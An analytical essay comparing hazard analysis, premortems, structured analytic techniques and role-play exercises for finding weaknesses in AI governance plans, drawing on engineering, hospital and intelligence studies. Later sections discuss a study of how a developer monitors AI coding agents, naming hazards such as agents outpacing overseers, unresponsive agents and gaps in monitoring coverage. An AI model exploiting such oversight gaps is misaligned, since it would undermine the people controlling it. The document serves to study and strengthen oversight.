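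However, only one person used each method, so it is impossible to separate the effect of the method from that of the analyst. The FMEA analyst had 20 years of experience in industry, and the STPA analyst had about five years in safety research. If they had swapped methods, the eight extra hazards might have been on the STPA list instead.

Some critics have redone published STPA examples and found omissions. *A comparison of STPA and ARP 4761* (Ladkin, 2014), a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, describes two reanalyses of an example from Leveson's book. Daniel Jackson, a computer scientist, used Alloy, a language for checking designs by computer, and noticed things that the STPA had missed. A member of Ladkin's research group then used a third method and noticed things that Jackson seemed to have missed.

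Leveson's team reworked an example from the aviation industry's own guidance and found hazards that the standard process left out. Ladkin, commenting on this comparison, accepts reworking an example as a standard way to compare methods, but is wary of generalising too much from the result. Ladkin describes a common response to such papers, that any doctoral student can improve a technique on one chosen example, and answers that when many papers show a traditional method missing things, it very probably does miss things. This is a fair criticism of the older methods, but it does not show that the newer one is complete. Someone who reworks an example knows the earlier answer and can choose an example that suits the new method. This also applies to Jackson's result, to Ladkin's own group, and to any hazard analysis of an AI policy that critics have already reviewed.

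Ladkin agrees with Leveson that the older methods are inadequate. He mentions two Australian incidents, in 2005 and 2008, in which software faults that the usual techniques could not have identified made airliners pitch up or down without a command from the pilots. Ladkin proposes adding completeness checks to the older methods, so that engineers do not have to learn a new theory of accidents. A person can therefore believe that FMEA misses important hazards without believing that STPA is the only solution.

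### A discussion with less structure

One engineering study did include something close to expert critique. For *Human-system integration risk assessment for automation in mining*, Hassall, Seligmann and colleagues held three one-day workshops in 2021, each with eight or nine people from the mining industry. The workshops considered driverless trucks, automated underground mining and a remotely operated coal plant.

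Each workshop began with a hazard identification discussion, or HAZID. A facilitator asked people to describe unwanted events and their causes and consequences, but gave them no procedure for thinking of these events. Participants found this easy and familiar, though one said that it "relies on past experience". The same people then used a version of FMEA, followed by SAfER and finally STPA. In SAfER, participants consider how workers might respond to a situation, for instance by guessing or by copying a colleague. The groups spent about 75 minutes on each method.

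Hassall and colleagues report that all four methods identified similar information. Participants rated the methods' overall effectiveness out of 5, giving SAfER 3.96, STPA 3.83, HAZID 3.78 and the version of FMEA 3.70. They thought the loosely structured discussion was the most useful for identifying threats. They rated STPA the hardest to learn, but many liked its control diagram, which one person described as a good way to get a team to agree on how the system works.

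Several limitations weaken the support this result seems to give the sceptics. The methods always came in the same order, so participants could copy hazards from the morning's discussion into the afternoon's tables, which would make the results look alike. None of the workshops completed the SAfER analysis, and the researchers did not collect the final ratings from the workshop on driverless trucks. The ratings also measure what people thought of the methods, not how many real hazards they found, and people may well prefer a familiar discussion even if it misses many hazards.

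### Reading with and without a method

Software engineers have tested structured reading against unaided reading more carefully. In *Comparing Detection Methods for Software Requirements Inspections* (1995), Porter, Votta and Basili asked 48 graduate students to look for errors, contradictions and omissions in documents that set out what a program should do. This task resembles reviewing a governance plan more closely than analysing a car's brakes does, because the students were looking for faults in a written description.

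The students worked in teams of three. Some read the documents however they liked, others used a checklist, and a third group used "scenarios", each a procedure for finding one kind of fault, such as a missing function. Members of a team had different scenarios, so together they covered several kinds of fault. The researchers had a list of the faults in each document, so they could measure recall, the share of those faults that the students found. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner could not.

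The teams with scenarios found faults at a rate about 35% higher than the others. Those with checklists did no better than those with no method. The students who used scenarios were especially good at finding the faults their scenarios described, and they were no worse than the others at finding the rest. This is encouraging for STPA, because a common worry about structured methods is that they make people overlook whatever the method does not cover.

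Porter and Votta later repeated the study with professional developers and again found an advantage for scenarios. Fusaro, Lanubile and Visaggio, who repeated it independently in 1997, found no evidence that scenarios worked better. These results give some support to the idea that structure helps readers find more, but the effect is not dependable.

The difference between a checklist of what to look for and a scenario that guides how reviewers look may matter for governance. STPA's questions are more like a scenario because they take the analyst through the plan action by action, while a list of topics such as "independence" and "transparency" is more like a checklist. The SaferAI graders found a great deal with their 65 criteria, but nobody has compared their findings with those of equally expert readers who had no criteria.

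### Two hospital teams, one process

A method that finds many weaknesses is less useful if its results depend mainly on who takes part. *Promoting patient safety using Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)* (Shebl, 2010) tested this in two London teaching hospitals that belonged to the same organisation and followed the same antibiotic guidelines. Two teams of seven separately analysed how staff prescribe, give and monitor vancomycin and gentamicin. These antibiotics can damage the kidneys or hearing if the dose is too high, so staff have to measure the level in the patient's blood.

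Each team included at least one senior doctor, a pharmacist and a nurse, and met four times for 90 minutes. Shebl gave both teams the same starting point, end point and ground rules. They drew similar flowcharts, and by coincidence each listed 50 ways the process could fail.

| | Team 1 | Team 2 | In common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 50 | 50 | 17 |
| Causes | 21 | 32 | 10 |
| Recommendations | 26 | 39 | 9 |
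| Five highest priorities | 5 | 5 | 0 |

Shebl reports a 17% overlap in failures, dividing the 17 shared failures by the two lists' combined total of 100. This understates the agreement because the total counts each shared failure twice. About a third of each team's failures were also on the other team's list.

The overlap gives a rough idea of how much both teams missed. Each team found 34% of the failures on the other's list. If each team's 50 failures were also 34% of all possible failures, the total would be about 147 (50 ÷ 0.34), of which the two teams together found 83. As in the earlier example of overlapping lists, the true total could be higher. It could also be lower, because the teams wrote at different levels of detail and Shebl may have missed some matches.

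Some of the differences came from the team members' jobs. The team with a laboratory manager made laboratory analysis a separate step, and the team with four pharmacists included two reviews by a pharmacist. An analysis of an AI policy would presumably also depend on how many of the analysts were engineers and how many were lawyers.

The teams disagreed even more about priorities. Team 1 was most worried about unclear changes to prescriptions and failures to check the patient's kidneys, while team 2 was most worried about nurses giving the drug at the wrong time or speed. The priority numbers for the 17 shared failures added up to 1,165 for team 1 and 4,518 for team 2. For example, both teams listed giving a drug to the wrong patient, but one gave it a priority number of 12 and the other 168. A hospital with money for five improvements would have chosen completely different ones depending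 on which team it asked.

### Checking the lists against real incidents

Shebl and colleagues then compared the teams' work with three years of incident reports from the same hospitals. The 14 team members worked in these hospitals, and each team had met for six hours. Of the 22 relevant incidents, 13 were of types that the teams had listed. The teams had not listed omitted doses, the most common type of incident in the reports, which accounted for seven of the other nine. In the remaining two, someone had prescribed the drug by the wrong route.

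It is hard to say how bad this result is. Both teams listed out-of-stock drugs and patients without an IV line, either of which could lead to a missed dose, so a more generous judge might have given them some credit. Incident reports are also a poor guide to what happens. Shebl and colleagues cite research in which reporting systems detected only about 6% of the harmful events found by searching patients' records. The other failures the teams listed may have happened without being reported, so it would be unfair to call them false alarms.

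An analyst who had applied STPA's question about missing actions to "give the drug" would almost certainly have listed an omitted dose. This supports using set questions, although it is easy to name the right question after seeing the answer.

Unaided critique also caught failures that two teams following a formal procedure had missed. Shebl and colleagues sent the finished analysis to 56 staff who had earlier declined to take part. Only three replied, all senior doctors. One pointed out that the teams had left out important failures, such as not checking for allergies and not recording the patient's weight and age. This doctor had the advantage of seeing the teams' list first, just as many STPA analysts have had of seeing someone else's fault tree.

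### Why the priority number misleads

The disagreement over priorities has a mathematical cause as well as a human one. The scores for severity, occurrence and detectability are ranks. Multiplying them gives a severity of 8 twice the weight of a severity of 4, although the scale shows only that 8 is worse.

The ranking in the FMEA of the invented governance plan depends on an arbitrary choice of labels. The late report scored 5 × 6 × 5 = 150, and the auditor clearing a dangerous model scored 8 × 4 × 5 = 160, so the auditor failure ranked higher. If the team had labeled the severity of a late report 6 instead of 5, the order of the severities would be the same, since the next one up was 8. But the late report would score 6 × 6 × 5 = 180 and rank above the auditor failure.

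Shebl and colleagues, drawing on work by the engineer John Bowles, describe several related problems with priority numbers. Three scores from 1 to 10 can produce only 120 different priority numbers, so 88% of the values between 1 and 1,000 never occur. The highest is 1,000 and the next highest is 900. Yet 24 combinations of scores give a priority number of 60, including some that describe rare disasters and some that describe frequent nuisances.

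A small disagreement can also have a large effect. Raising severity by one point adds 64 to the priority number if occurrence and detectability are both 8, but only 24 if they are 3 and 8. Disagreements about scores are often larger than one point. *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* reports on an FMEA of lung radiotherapy at a British centre, where staff first scored 34 possible failures separately. For half of these failures, the scores for severity, occurrence or detectability differed by more than 5 points. If one person scores a failure's severity as 2 and another scores it as 8, and they agree on the other two scores, the second person's priority number is four times as high.

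The staff then met and agreed on final scores. The error they gave the highest priority was coaching a patient's breathing unnecessarily, which can enlarge the area that receives radiation. It had a severity of 5 and a priority number of 400. Overriding a failed check of the radiation dose had a severity of 9 but a priority number of only 360. It may make sense to deal with the breathing problem first because the staff thought it much more common, but not just because 400 is higher than 360.

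Shebl and colleagues suggest that a team can keep the useful part of FMEA, in which people from different professions go through a process together, and leave out the scores. They also recommend that teams use incident reports and audits as well as their own experience. The case against the priority number is stronger than the case against FMEA as a whole, and it does not apply to STPA or to fault trees without probabilities. An FMEA team could set priorities by discussing the most severe failures first.

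### Is STPA more consistent?

STPA would not necessarily do better than FMEA did. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with systems, tested STPA and two newer methods that also consider a system as a whole. Three groups of participants used the methods on two occasions. The researchers checked whether people got the same results the second time and how well their results matched a reference set of risks. They used signal detection theory, which counts false alarms as well as correct answers, so participants could not score well just by listing every risk they could think of.

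STPA identified the most risks, as it had in Stuttgart. But the reliability and accuracy of all three methods were only weak to moderate, with no statistically significant differences between them. A person who repeats an STPA of the same system may therefore get a noticeably different list of risks. This is more worrying than the disagreement between the hospital teams, because those teams had different members with different knowledge.

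A fairly simple remedy is to pool several people's analyses. In *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System*, Dallat and Salmon studied Net-HARMS, one of the two newer methods. Individual participants did poorly, but accuracy improved significantly when the researchers pooled everyone's analyses. This may be because different people notice different problems. The hospital teams each listed 50 failures, but their combined list had 83.

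Pooling should also add false alarms, but some of these may be real risks. Experts who reviewed the risks that Dallat and Salmon had counted as false alarms concluded that some might be credible. The reference list may therefore have been incomplete, and participants may have lost marks for identifying risks that its compilers had missed. Other tests that rely on an expert's list could have the same flaw, which may make hazard analysis look less accurate than it is.

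Pooling findings does not necessarily require a meeting. In the experiment by Porter, Votta and Basili, team members read the documents separately and then met. The meetings produced no net gain, because teams noticed some new faults but lost about as many that individual members had already found. Fusaro, Lanubile and Visaggio confirmed this lack of gain, though they could not confirm the advantage of scenarios. It may be better for analysts to work separately, at least until someone has merged their lists without dropping anything.

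### Expert reviewers disagree too

To judge hazard analysts fairly for disagreeing, we need to know how often ordinary reviewers disagree. One of the best measurements comes from NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. In 2014 its organisers sent 166 papers to two separate committees, which did not know which papers they shared. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the papers, and each rejected more than half of those the other accepted. The overall disagreement rate was lower because most submissions are rejected, and it is easy to agree on those. The organisers repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers and got a similar result.

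The committees agreed on a bit less than half of the accepted papers, and the hospital teams agreed on about a third of the failures. These figures are not directly comparable, because the committees chose from a fixed set of papers, while the teams had to think of failures themselves, which gave them many more ways to differ. The committees could also accept only a limited number of papers, so two reviewers could notice the same flaws in a paper and still disagree about whether to accept it.

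A closer comparison would count how many of the flaws mentioned by one reviewer of a paper were also mentioned by another. Even so, the NeurIPS results make it hard to argue that expert judgement is consistent and hazard analysis is not. Both depend heavily on who does the work. An AI company that asks two well-qualified people to comment on its safety framework should expect two rather different lists of complaints.

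Hazard analysis may make disagreements easier to trace. Someone can compare two FMEA teams' flowcharts and tables to find where they diverged, as Shebl did with the laboratory step. It is much harder to tell why one reviewer mentioned a problem and another did not.

### What carries over to governance plans

The inconsistency between teams probably carries over to governance plans. Like a governance plan, the hospital process had written rules, involved several professions and had many points where one person relied on another to pass on information. The hospital teams had also watched their process work and fail every day for years, whereas hardly anybody has experience of pausing the training of a dangerous model. Two teams analysing a plan for such a pause might therefore agree even less than the hospital teams did.

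The size of STPA's lead is less likely to carry over. The Stuttgart students had complete design documents for systems in which a computer sends a few clear commands. STPA's questions suit a command such as "open the doors" very well. They also suit an order to pause a model, but are less suited to a minister's reluctance to give that order or a company's habit of ignoring its safety team. A governance plan also leaves out much more detail than a train door design, so analysts have to fill in more of the control structure themselves and have more opportunities to differ.

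The inspection experiments are the best model for a test on governance plans. Researchers could plant weaknesses in a realistic plan and randomly assign policy experts to review it with STPA, with a checklist or with no method. Each expert would have the same number of hours, including training. Judges who did not know which method each expert had used would count the planted weaknesses each expert found, the false alarms, and any real weaknesses the researchers had not planted.

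The choice of which weaknesses to plant could easily determine which method does best. A plan full of missing deadlines and duties assigned to no one would favour STPA and gap analysis, while a plan that relied on a false belief about how companies compete would favour experienced critics. Researchers would need to plant both kinds, preferably in proportions taken from real policies that have failed. AI has few such policies so far, so researchers might have to use examples from drug regulation or aviation.

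An AI company can check how consistent its own reviews are without waiting for such a test. It could divide its experts into two groups with a similar mix of skills, have each group examine the same policy separately, and compare their lists of findings before anyone discusses them. If only a third of the findings match, the company should assume that many weaknesses are on neither list, whichever method the groups used.

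## Do premortems and scenario workshops find the same weaknesses with less structure?

Premortems and scenario workshops probably find some of the same weaknesses as hazard analysis, but nobody seems to have tried all three on the same governance plan. In a premortem, people imagine that a plan has already failed and explain why. In a scenario workshop, they discuss or act out how events could unfold under the plan. Both methods give people more direction than a request for comments, but neither requires them to go through the plan rule by rule. A company whose two groups of experts listed very different weaknesses might well try one of these methods next.

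### How a premortem works

The psychologist Gary Klein described the premortem in a 2007 article for managers. Collins, in *The premortem*, sets out its five steps:

1. The leader briefs the team on the plan.
2. The leader announces that the plan has failed spectacularly.
3. Each person privately writes down every possible reason for the failure, including reasons they would normally keep to themselves out of politeness or for political reasons.
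4. Starting with the project manager, people take turns reading out one reason each until the team has recorded them all.
5. The project manager goes through the list and looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

For the invented plan, the leader might announce that it is day 60, that a model available since day 21 has helped somebody make a weapon, and that the agency never ordered a pause. An official might write that the minister had asked for more time, and one of the developer's engineers that everyone on the team knew the test was weak. People often don't volunteer such simple points when a colleague asks if they have any concerns, but explaining why the plan failed is no longer disloyal once the leader has declared it a failure.

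Like the top event of a fault tree, the announcement focuses the team on one failure. A team told that the agency never ordered a pause will not think much about a pause that never ends. A vaguer announcement lets the team consider more kinds of failure, but also makes it easier for people to repeat their usual complaints. The team could do several rounds with a different failure each time, but it would then be doing part of a hazard analysis.

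Collins retells two of Klein's examples. In a military project on software for planning air campaigns, a previously silent team member pointed out that the algorithms would run badly on laptops in the field. The developers knew of a shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it. In another organisation, a research team realised it would not have time to prepare a business case before a corporate review, which nobody had mentioned in a 90-minute kickoff meeting. STPA is supposed to be good at finding timing problems like this, and here people found one without a diagram. But both examples are success stories from Klein, who invented the method.

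### Does it find 30% more?

Advocates of the premortem often cite a 30% figure from a 1989 study by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington. The study found that people who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. Klein's article says the study found that imagining an event has already happened "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". Collins points out that this description is not quite accurate. The study did not assess the quality of the reasons, so it doesn't support the word "correctly".

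The 30% figure doesn't show whether the extra reasons are real weaknesses. Suppose a reviewer who would have listed 10 reasons now lists 13. The three extra reasons could be real weaknesses, in which case a small change of wording has helped a lot, or false alarms, which leave recall unchanged and give somebody more to read.

Veinott, Klein and Wiggins tested the premortem in 2010. They asked 178 university students to assess a lockdown plan for H1N1 flu under five conditions. According to Collins, imagining that the plan had failed reduced the students' confidence in it about twice as much as listing pros and cons or listing only cons. When the students then thought of solutions, confidence rose most in the premortem group. Lower confidence is an improvement only if the students had been overconfident in the plan. The later rise could mean that they had fixed the plan, or just that making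 suggestions made them feel better.

Gallop and Bischoff (2016) came much closer to measuring what matters for governance plans. According to Collins, they randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six and trained each team in either brainstorming or the premortem. Each team had 45 minutes to find risks in a plan for adding a proximity fuse to a torpedo, and to recommend changes to that plan. A panel of senior academics, who did not know which method each team had used, scored the risks for creativity and plausibility. The premortem teams found significantly more risks that scored well on both, and proposed more effective changes.

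The scenario came from a real project, so the panel could also check whether the teams thought of serious events that the original planners had missed. The premortem teams did better at this too. This is good evidence that the premortem beats ordinary brainstorming, at least for engineers discussing a technical project. It doesn't show how a premortem compares with hazard analysis, because no team used hazard analysis.

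### Structured techniques in intelligence analysis

Intelligence analysts, like reviewers of governance plans, judge what governments and other groups will do from incomplete evidence. After the attacks of September 2001 and the mistaken assessment of Iraq's weapons, Congress required US intelligence agencies to use structured analytic techniques, such as checking the assumptions behind a judgement, arguing the opposite case and developing alternative scenarios. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) complain in *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy* that agencies adopted most of these techniques because they looked sensible, and made little effort to test them.

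In *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a study by the US research organisation RAND, Artner, Girven and Bruce (2016) reviewed 63 finished intelligence documents, of which 18 made some visible use of a structured technique. They judged that the 18 generally considered a broader range of outcomes, while the others tended to assume that current trends would continue. However, about half of the 18 used alternative scenarios, which can hardly be written without considering several outcomes. The reviewers also thought that many of the documents without structured techniques were incisive. They did not check whether the forecasts came true.

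Artner and colleagues summarise some discouraging earlier research. In two experiments by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, developing scenarios made people's predictions less accurate. Defenders of scenarios reply that agencies use them to prepare policymakers for several possible futures, not to predict which one will happen. Other studies found that a devil's advocate sometimes made people more confident in the view they already preferred. The same could happen at an AI company that appoints someone to object to its safety framework, especially if everyone knows that objecting is part of that person's job.

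#### Competing hypotheses

Researchers have tested one technique, the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), several times. The analyst makes a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence, and scores every cell from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent). The analyst then adds up only the negative scores and prefers the hypothesis with the total closest to zero. The method is meant to stop people from collecting support for a favourite theory.

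Mandel and colleagues show how this rule can mislead. Suppose hypothesis A scores 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2, while hypothesis B scores 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1. ACH ranks B above A, although four of the five pieces of evidence strongly support A.

In *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) randomly assigned 50 British intelligence analysts either to learn and use ACH or to work however they liked. The analysts had to judge which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's size, 12 facts about the man, and how common each characteristic was in each tribe.

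| | ACH | No set method |
|---|---|---|
| Identified all 12 relevant facts | 92% | 68% |
| Checked whether other assumptions would change the conclusion | 60% | 4% |
| Used the sizes of the tribes | 12% | 52% |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 64% | 100% |
| Chose the most likely tribe | 36% | 33% |

The 100% covers only the 16 analysts in that group whose working the researchers could check.

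ACH made the analysts more thorough, much as advocates of hazard analysis would hope. But it has no step for considering how common each tribe is, and most of the analysts who used it ignored this information. In the software inspection experiments, readers who followed a procedure were no worse at noticing what it left out. The ACH result suggests that we can't rely on this when the information a procedure leaves out matters to the answer.

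The two groups differed less in practice than their labels suggest. Sixteen of the 25 analysts with no set method drew a table anyway, while only five of the 25 ACH analysts followed the rule to count only inconsistent evidence. An experiment on governance plans would probably have the same problem, because experts may invent a method if they aren't given one, or not fully follow the one they are given.

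Mandel and colleagues examined the probabilities that the same 50 analysts gave for each tribe. The ACH group was off by 26 percentage points on average and the other group by 21, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Random numbers would have been off by 33. The ACH group was much better at rating how useful each fact was, but analysts in that group who rated the facts well gave barely more accurate probabilities than those who didn't. So a method can help people judge which facts are useful without making their conclusions much more accurate.

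Simple arithmetic helped more than ACH did. Mandel and colleagues adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100%, then averaged the results for all 50 analysts, which reduced the error by 61%. Most of the benefit of averaging came from combining just two or three analysts. But averaging random numbers reduced the error by a similar amount, so the improvement is weak evidence of the analysts' collective wisdom.

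Later tests have not strengthened the case for ACH. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, gave 227 Canadian graduates a more realistic task, which was to judge whether graffiti was by a gang member or a street artist. The evidence used vague words such as "likely" and came from informants of varying reliability. People who used ACH were no more consistent in their reasoning than those who didn't. Mandel worked on all three of these studies, so they are not fully independent. But Karvetski and Mandel also cite a 2019 experiment by Whitesmith, in which ACH did not reduce people's tendency to favour evidence for what they already believed.

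Chang, Berdini, Mandel and Tetlock (2018) argued that structured techniques in general push analysts away from one bias without checking whether they already have the opposite one. For example, a warning about overconfidence could make a cautious analyst even more hesitant. They also argued that dividing a judgement into many vaguely defined steps gives people more opportunities to be inconsistent. Both criticisms could apply to governance reviews. A premortem may lower confidence in a sound plan, and two STPA analysts may disagree about what counts as a control action.

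Some evidence from outside ACH supports the point about inconsistency. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Structured Argumentation Using the Toulmin Argument Formalism*, people analysed two articles of about 2,000 words each using a standard scheme for breaking an argument into its parts. The scheme helped with only one article, and people produced very different structures from the same text.

This evidence doesn't settle whether structure helps people find weaknesses. The analysts in the ACH experiment started with all four possible answers, whereas someone reviewing a governance plan has to think of the possibilities first. The strongest lesson for hazard analysis is probably that a method can look sensible and have experienced practitioners' support without improving anyone's conclusions.

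Gustafson, in *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military*, argues that the main value of structured techniques is making reasoning better, more transparent and easier to defend, even if the gains in accuracy are modest. But more than a third of the ACH analysts reached conclusions that didn't match their own tables, so a table doesn't always show how an analyst reached a conclusion. Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026), in *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, want to bring the techniques closer to forecasting methods, which would at least produce more predictions that people could check later.

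### AI scenario exercises

Scenario exercises make players react to each other, which premortems and ACH tables don't. One of the best-documented examples in AI governance is Intelligence Rising, a game in which players act as the leaders of governments and AI companies while AI becomes more powerful. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on the facilitators' experience of 43 games. It reports that races to develop AI were destabilising, that players often made international agreements which then came under strain, and that cybersecurity and unexpected crises could change the course of a game.

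These observations are plausible, but they are mostly about how players behaved. If a company's player secretly breaks an agreement, the player may be unusually ruthless, or may have come to a game about AI races expecting to race. To make this a finding about the plan, somebody has to identify a weakness in the rules that made cheating easy and would remain with a more honest player, such as giving nobody the right to inspect the company's computers.

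Running many games reduces the influence of any one player, but every game still reflects the designers' assumptions. If the rules make it easy to steal a model, cybersecurity will seem crucial in all 43 games. A facilitator could test this by changing the rule and seeing whether the players' agreements still fail.

*AI 2027*, published by Kokotajlo and colleagues in 2025, drew on about 25 tabletop exercises to tell a detailed story about how AI might develop. Writing such a story is different from testing a particular set of rules. The exercises may have suggested reactions that a single writer would not have thought of, but added detail can make a story more convincing while making the whole story less likely to come true. Tetlock's experiments on scenarios are a reason to be careful here.

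Governments also run exercises on AI. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency held two in 2024 on how companies and officials should respond to AI security incidents. In January 2025 it published a playbook, drawing on the exercises, for sharing information about such incidents. An exercise like this tests a specific procedure, so if a player doesn't know whom to call, the organisers can check whether the procedure names anyone.

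### What each would tend to miss

The invented plan's third rule, which lets the agency order a pause any time up to day 58, shows why role-play and hazard analysis might find different weaknesses.

Suppose several people act out the plan, and the one playing the developer learns on day 14 that the agency is worried. The developer deploys the model on day 21 and quickly signs up as many hospitals and banks as possible. By the time the auditor reports on day 28, a pause would disrupt all of them. The developer then offers to restrict a few features if the agency doesn't order a pause, and the agency accepts.

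The STPA had already found that a dangerous model could be in use for 37 days before the latest permitted order, but it treated those days only as a delay. In the role-play, the developer could also use them to make a pause too disruptive for the agency to order. A good STPA analyst could add this under the causes of a missing order, but the four standard questions don't cover what a clever opponent would do with the time. Someone playing the developer has an obvious reason to think about it.

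Role-play has a different blind spot. The plan gives nobody the authority to lift a pause, but the players might never notice. The question doesn't come up if the game ends when the agency makes its decision. If the game continues, the person playing the agency will probably just announce that the pause is over, and everyone will carry on. Players easily fill gaps in the rules, including the gaps they are supposed to find. A facilitator can partly fix this by writing down every rule the players have to invent.

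The length of a turn can also hide problems. If each turn represents a month, the developer's deployment on day 21 and the auditor's deadline on day 28 both fall in the first turn, so the players may never notice that deployment comes first. STPA makes the analyst ask about the order of events.

A premortem could catch either problem, depending on who takes part. Someone who has negotiated with regulators might think of the hospitals and banks, and a lawyer might notice that the pause has no end. But the premortem starts with the announcement that a dangerous model has caused a disaster, which would steer both of them away from considering the harm of pausing a safe model for too long.

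This contrast between role-play and hazard analysis is inferred from how the methods work, and nobody has measured it. There is some evidence for the part about role-play in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002), which compared ways of predicting what the parties to six real conflicts had decided. People who acted out the conflicts were right 64% of the time, compared with 37% for game theorists and 28% for people using unaided judgement. This suggests that interaction can reveal moves a reader would not expect. But the study did not test whether role-play finds the rules that allowed those decisions, and it did not test hazard analysis.

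There is weaker evidence that hazard analysis is better than role-play at finding unassigned duties, because even the NASA comparison did not include role-play.

Organisers of AI exercises could compare the methods fairly easily, since they already run the same game many times. Some groups could play out a plan with planted weaknesses while others spend the same number of hours on a premortem or gap analysis of it. Each group would then list the weaknesses it found and the rule that caused each one.

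## Does a documented analysis make a governance plan easier to audit?

A documented hazard analysis usually makes a governance plan easier to audit, but it can also make a bad plan look as if somebody has checked it. A premortem or role-play might find the same weaknesses, but it often produces only a list of worries. Hazard analysts also record where each worry came from, and advocates think the record is worth having even if none of the worries are new.

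### What an outsider can follow

One finding about the invented plan was that nobody has to tell the agency when the developer deploys a model. A reader can trace this to rule 4, which permits deployment without requiring notice, and to the assumption that an official who thinks the model is still in the laboratory won't hurry. A reader who disagrees can say which of the two is wrong. If a critic had written only that the agency might be slow, the reader would have to guess why.

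The record is also useful when the plan changes. Suppose the drafters move the first day for deployment from day 21 to day 28. The period in which a dangerous model could be in use shrinks from 37 days to 30, and the auditor's warning now arrives no later than deployment, so those findings need to be revised. The findings about lifting a pause and updating the threshold do not depend on the date, so they do not need to be reopened.

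Mylius makes the same argument about AI companies, where the alternative is often a long text or knowledge that only the current staff have. Mylius also describes how to build a safety case from an STPA. The top claim, that the system is safe to deploy, rests on claims that the company has prevented each loss. Those rest on claims about hazards, then control actions, then the causes of unsafe actions, and finally on evidence that a safeguard exists for each cause. If an incident disproves an assumption at the bottom, staff can work upward to see which claims no longer hold.

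*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, the study of how a developer governs its AI coding agents, contains a real chain of this kind, which is shortened below.

| Step | Entry |
|---|---|
| Loss | People lose control of the company's internal infrastructure or code |
| Hazard | The safeguards do not match the model's capabilities or autonomy |
| Constraint | The safeguards must match or exceed them at all times |
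| Unsafe control action | The safety team shuts down an agent after it has already produced harmful output |
| Causes | The decision procedure takes too long, or the warning reaches the team late |
| Safeguard | Detect the mismatch, then strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model to what they can cover |

The last row is a requirement, and an auditor would still have to ask the company for evidence that the requirement is met. But the auditor would know what to ask for and why. If the company later changed how warnings reach the safety team, the auditor could look up "late warning" in the full list of causes and find four unsafe actions it can cause, including an engineer failing to shut down an agent that has stopped responding.

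Publishing the links also lets outsiders find mistakes in them. Carlucci and colleagues list a hazard in which agents act faster than their overseers can notice and intervene. The study's table links a late shutdown to three other hazards but not to this one, even though it looks like an obvious example. Anyone using the links to collect all the findings about slow oversight would miss the late shutdown.

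An auditor can also check the table's blank cells. The table covers seven control actions, and the column for wrong duration is empty for all of them. The timing cell is also empty for replacing an agent's output with that of a more trusted model, though replacing harmful output too late seems about as dangerous as a late shutdown. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that they present only part of what a full analysis would produce, but a blank could still mean that the analysts looked and found nothing, that the question did not apply, or that they did not get to it. Analysts should write the reason in the cell so that an auditor can tell which it was.

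These complaints would be very hard to make about an ordinary critique, because a reviewer who doesn't mention late replacement leaves no empty cell that shows the omission.

### Turning silence into a request

Public documents leave out a lot, and an analyst can ask the company about each omission. Carlucci and colleagues checked a developer's stated requirements against research, journalism and whistleblower accounts, marked each requirement as evidenced, violated or unknown, and turned every unknown into a request for disclosure.

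For example, a developer's plan depends on staff properly investigating incidents after a model misbehaves. The study quotes Anthropic's statement that it had not evaluated how well its follow-up investigations caught the behaviour of misaligned models. Without other evidence, the verdict would have to be "unknown", and the request would be for Anthropic to test its investigations and report the result. This request is more useful to a regulator than a general demand for transparency, because the regulator can see whether the company has supplied the result.

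However, the number of "unknown" verdicts measures how much outsiders can see, so ranking companies' safety by it would be a mistake. Whistleblowers and journalists mostly report things that have gone wrong, so a requirement that a company quietly meets will probably stay unknown. A well-run company could therefore have as many unknowns as a badly run one whose problems nobody has reported.

Some requests are also much easier to answer than others. A company can settle who has the authority to pause a model in one sentence. It can't settle in a sentence whether code reviewers are still reading carefully, because the answer may change from month to month. For questions like this, Carlucci and colleagues want companies to report figures regularly, such as:

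- the share of agents' activity that the company monitors
- the time between an alert and an intervention
- the amount of agent-written code compared with reviewers' capacity
- the number and age of exceptions to the usual permissions

Exact figures could help an attacker by showing which activity nobody monitors. Under the study's proposal, companies would therefore publish totals or redacted indicators in their safety reports and give the full data in confidence to a designated auditor, which could be a national AI safety institute or a contractor.

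The division seems sensible, but the public half is weak by itself. Suppose a company handles 99 alerts in 10 minutes each and leaves one for 24 hours. The average is about 24 minutes, which sounds fine, but the alert left for a day may be the only one that mattered. Only the auditor would see that delay. The public would have to trust that the auditor looked and was free to complain, and the history of safety documents gives some reasons not to take that for granted.

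### The Nimrod

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had ignited on a hot air duct. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry, which published *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

The aircraft had a safety case, which its manufacturer, BAE Systems, drew up with a Ministry of Defence project team between 2001 and 2005. QinetiQ was the independent adviser. In the Review's executive summary, Haddon-Cave calls the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and concludes that a careful safety case would have prevented the accident.

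The document listed the fire hazard as H73, but BAE Systems had not assessed it properly and had left it "Open" and "Unclassified". Many of the other hazards were in a similar state, with 40% open and 30% unclassified. At the handover meetings, the company gave the impression that it had finished the job. The ministry's team later classified H73 as "Tolerable", and QinetiQ signed off the work without having read any of BAE Systems' reports.

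According to Army Technology, Baber, who had led the project team, said the hazard analysis had graded an explosion in that part of the aircraft as "improbable", and that a higher grade would have led to further action.

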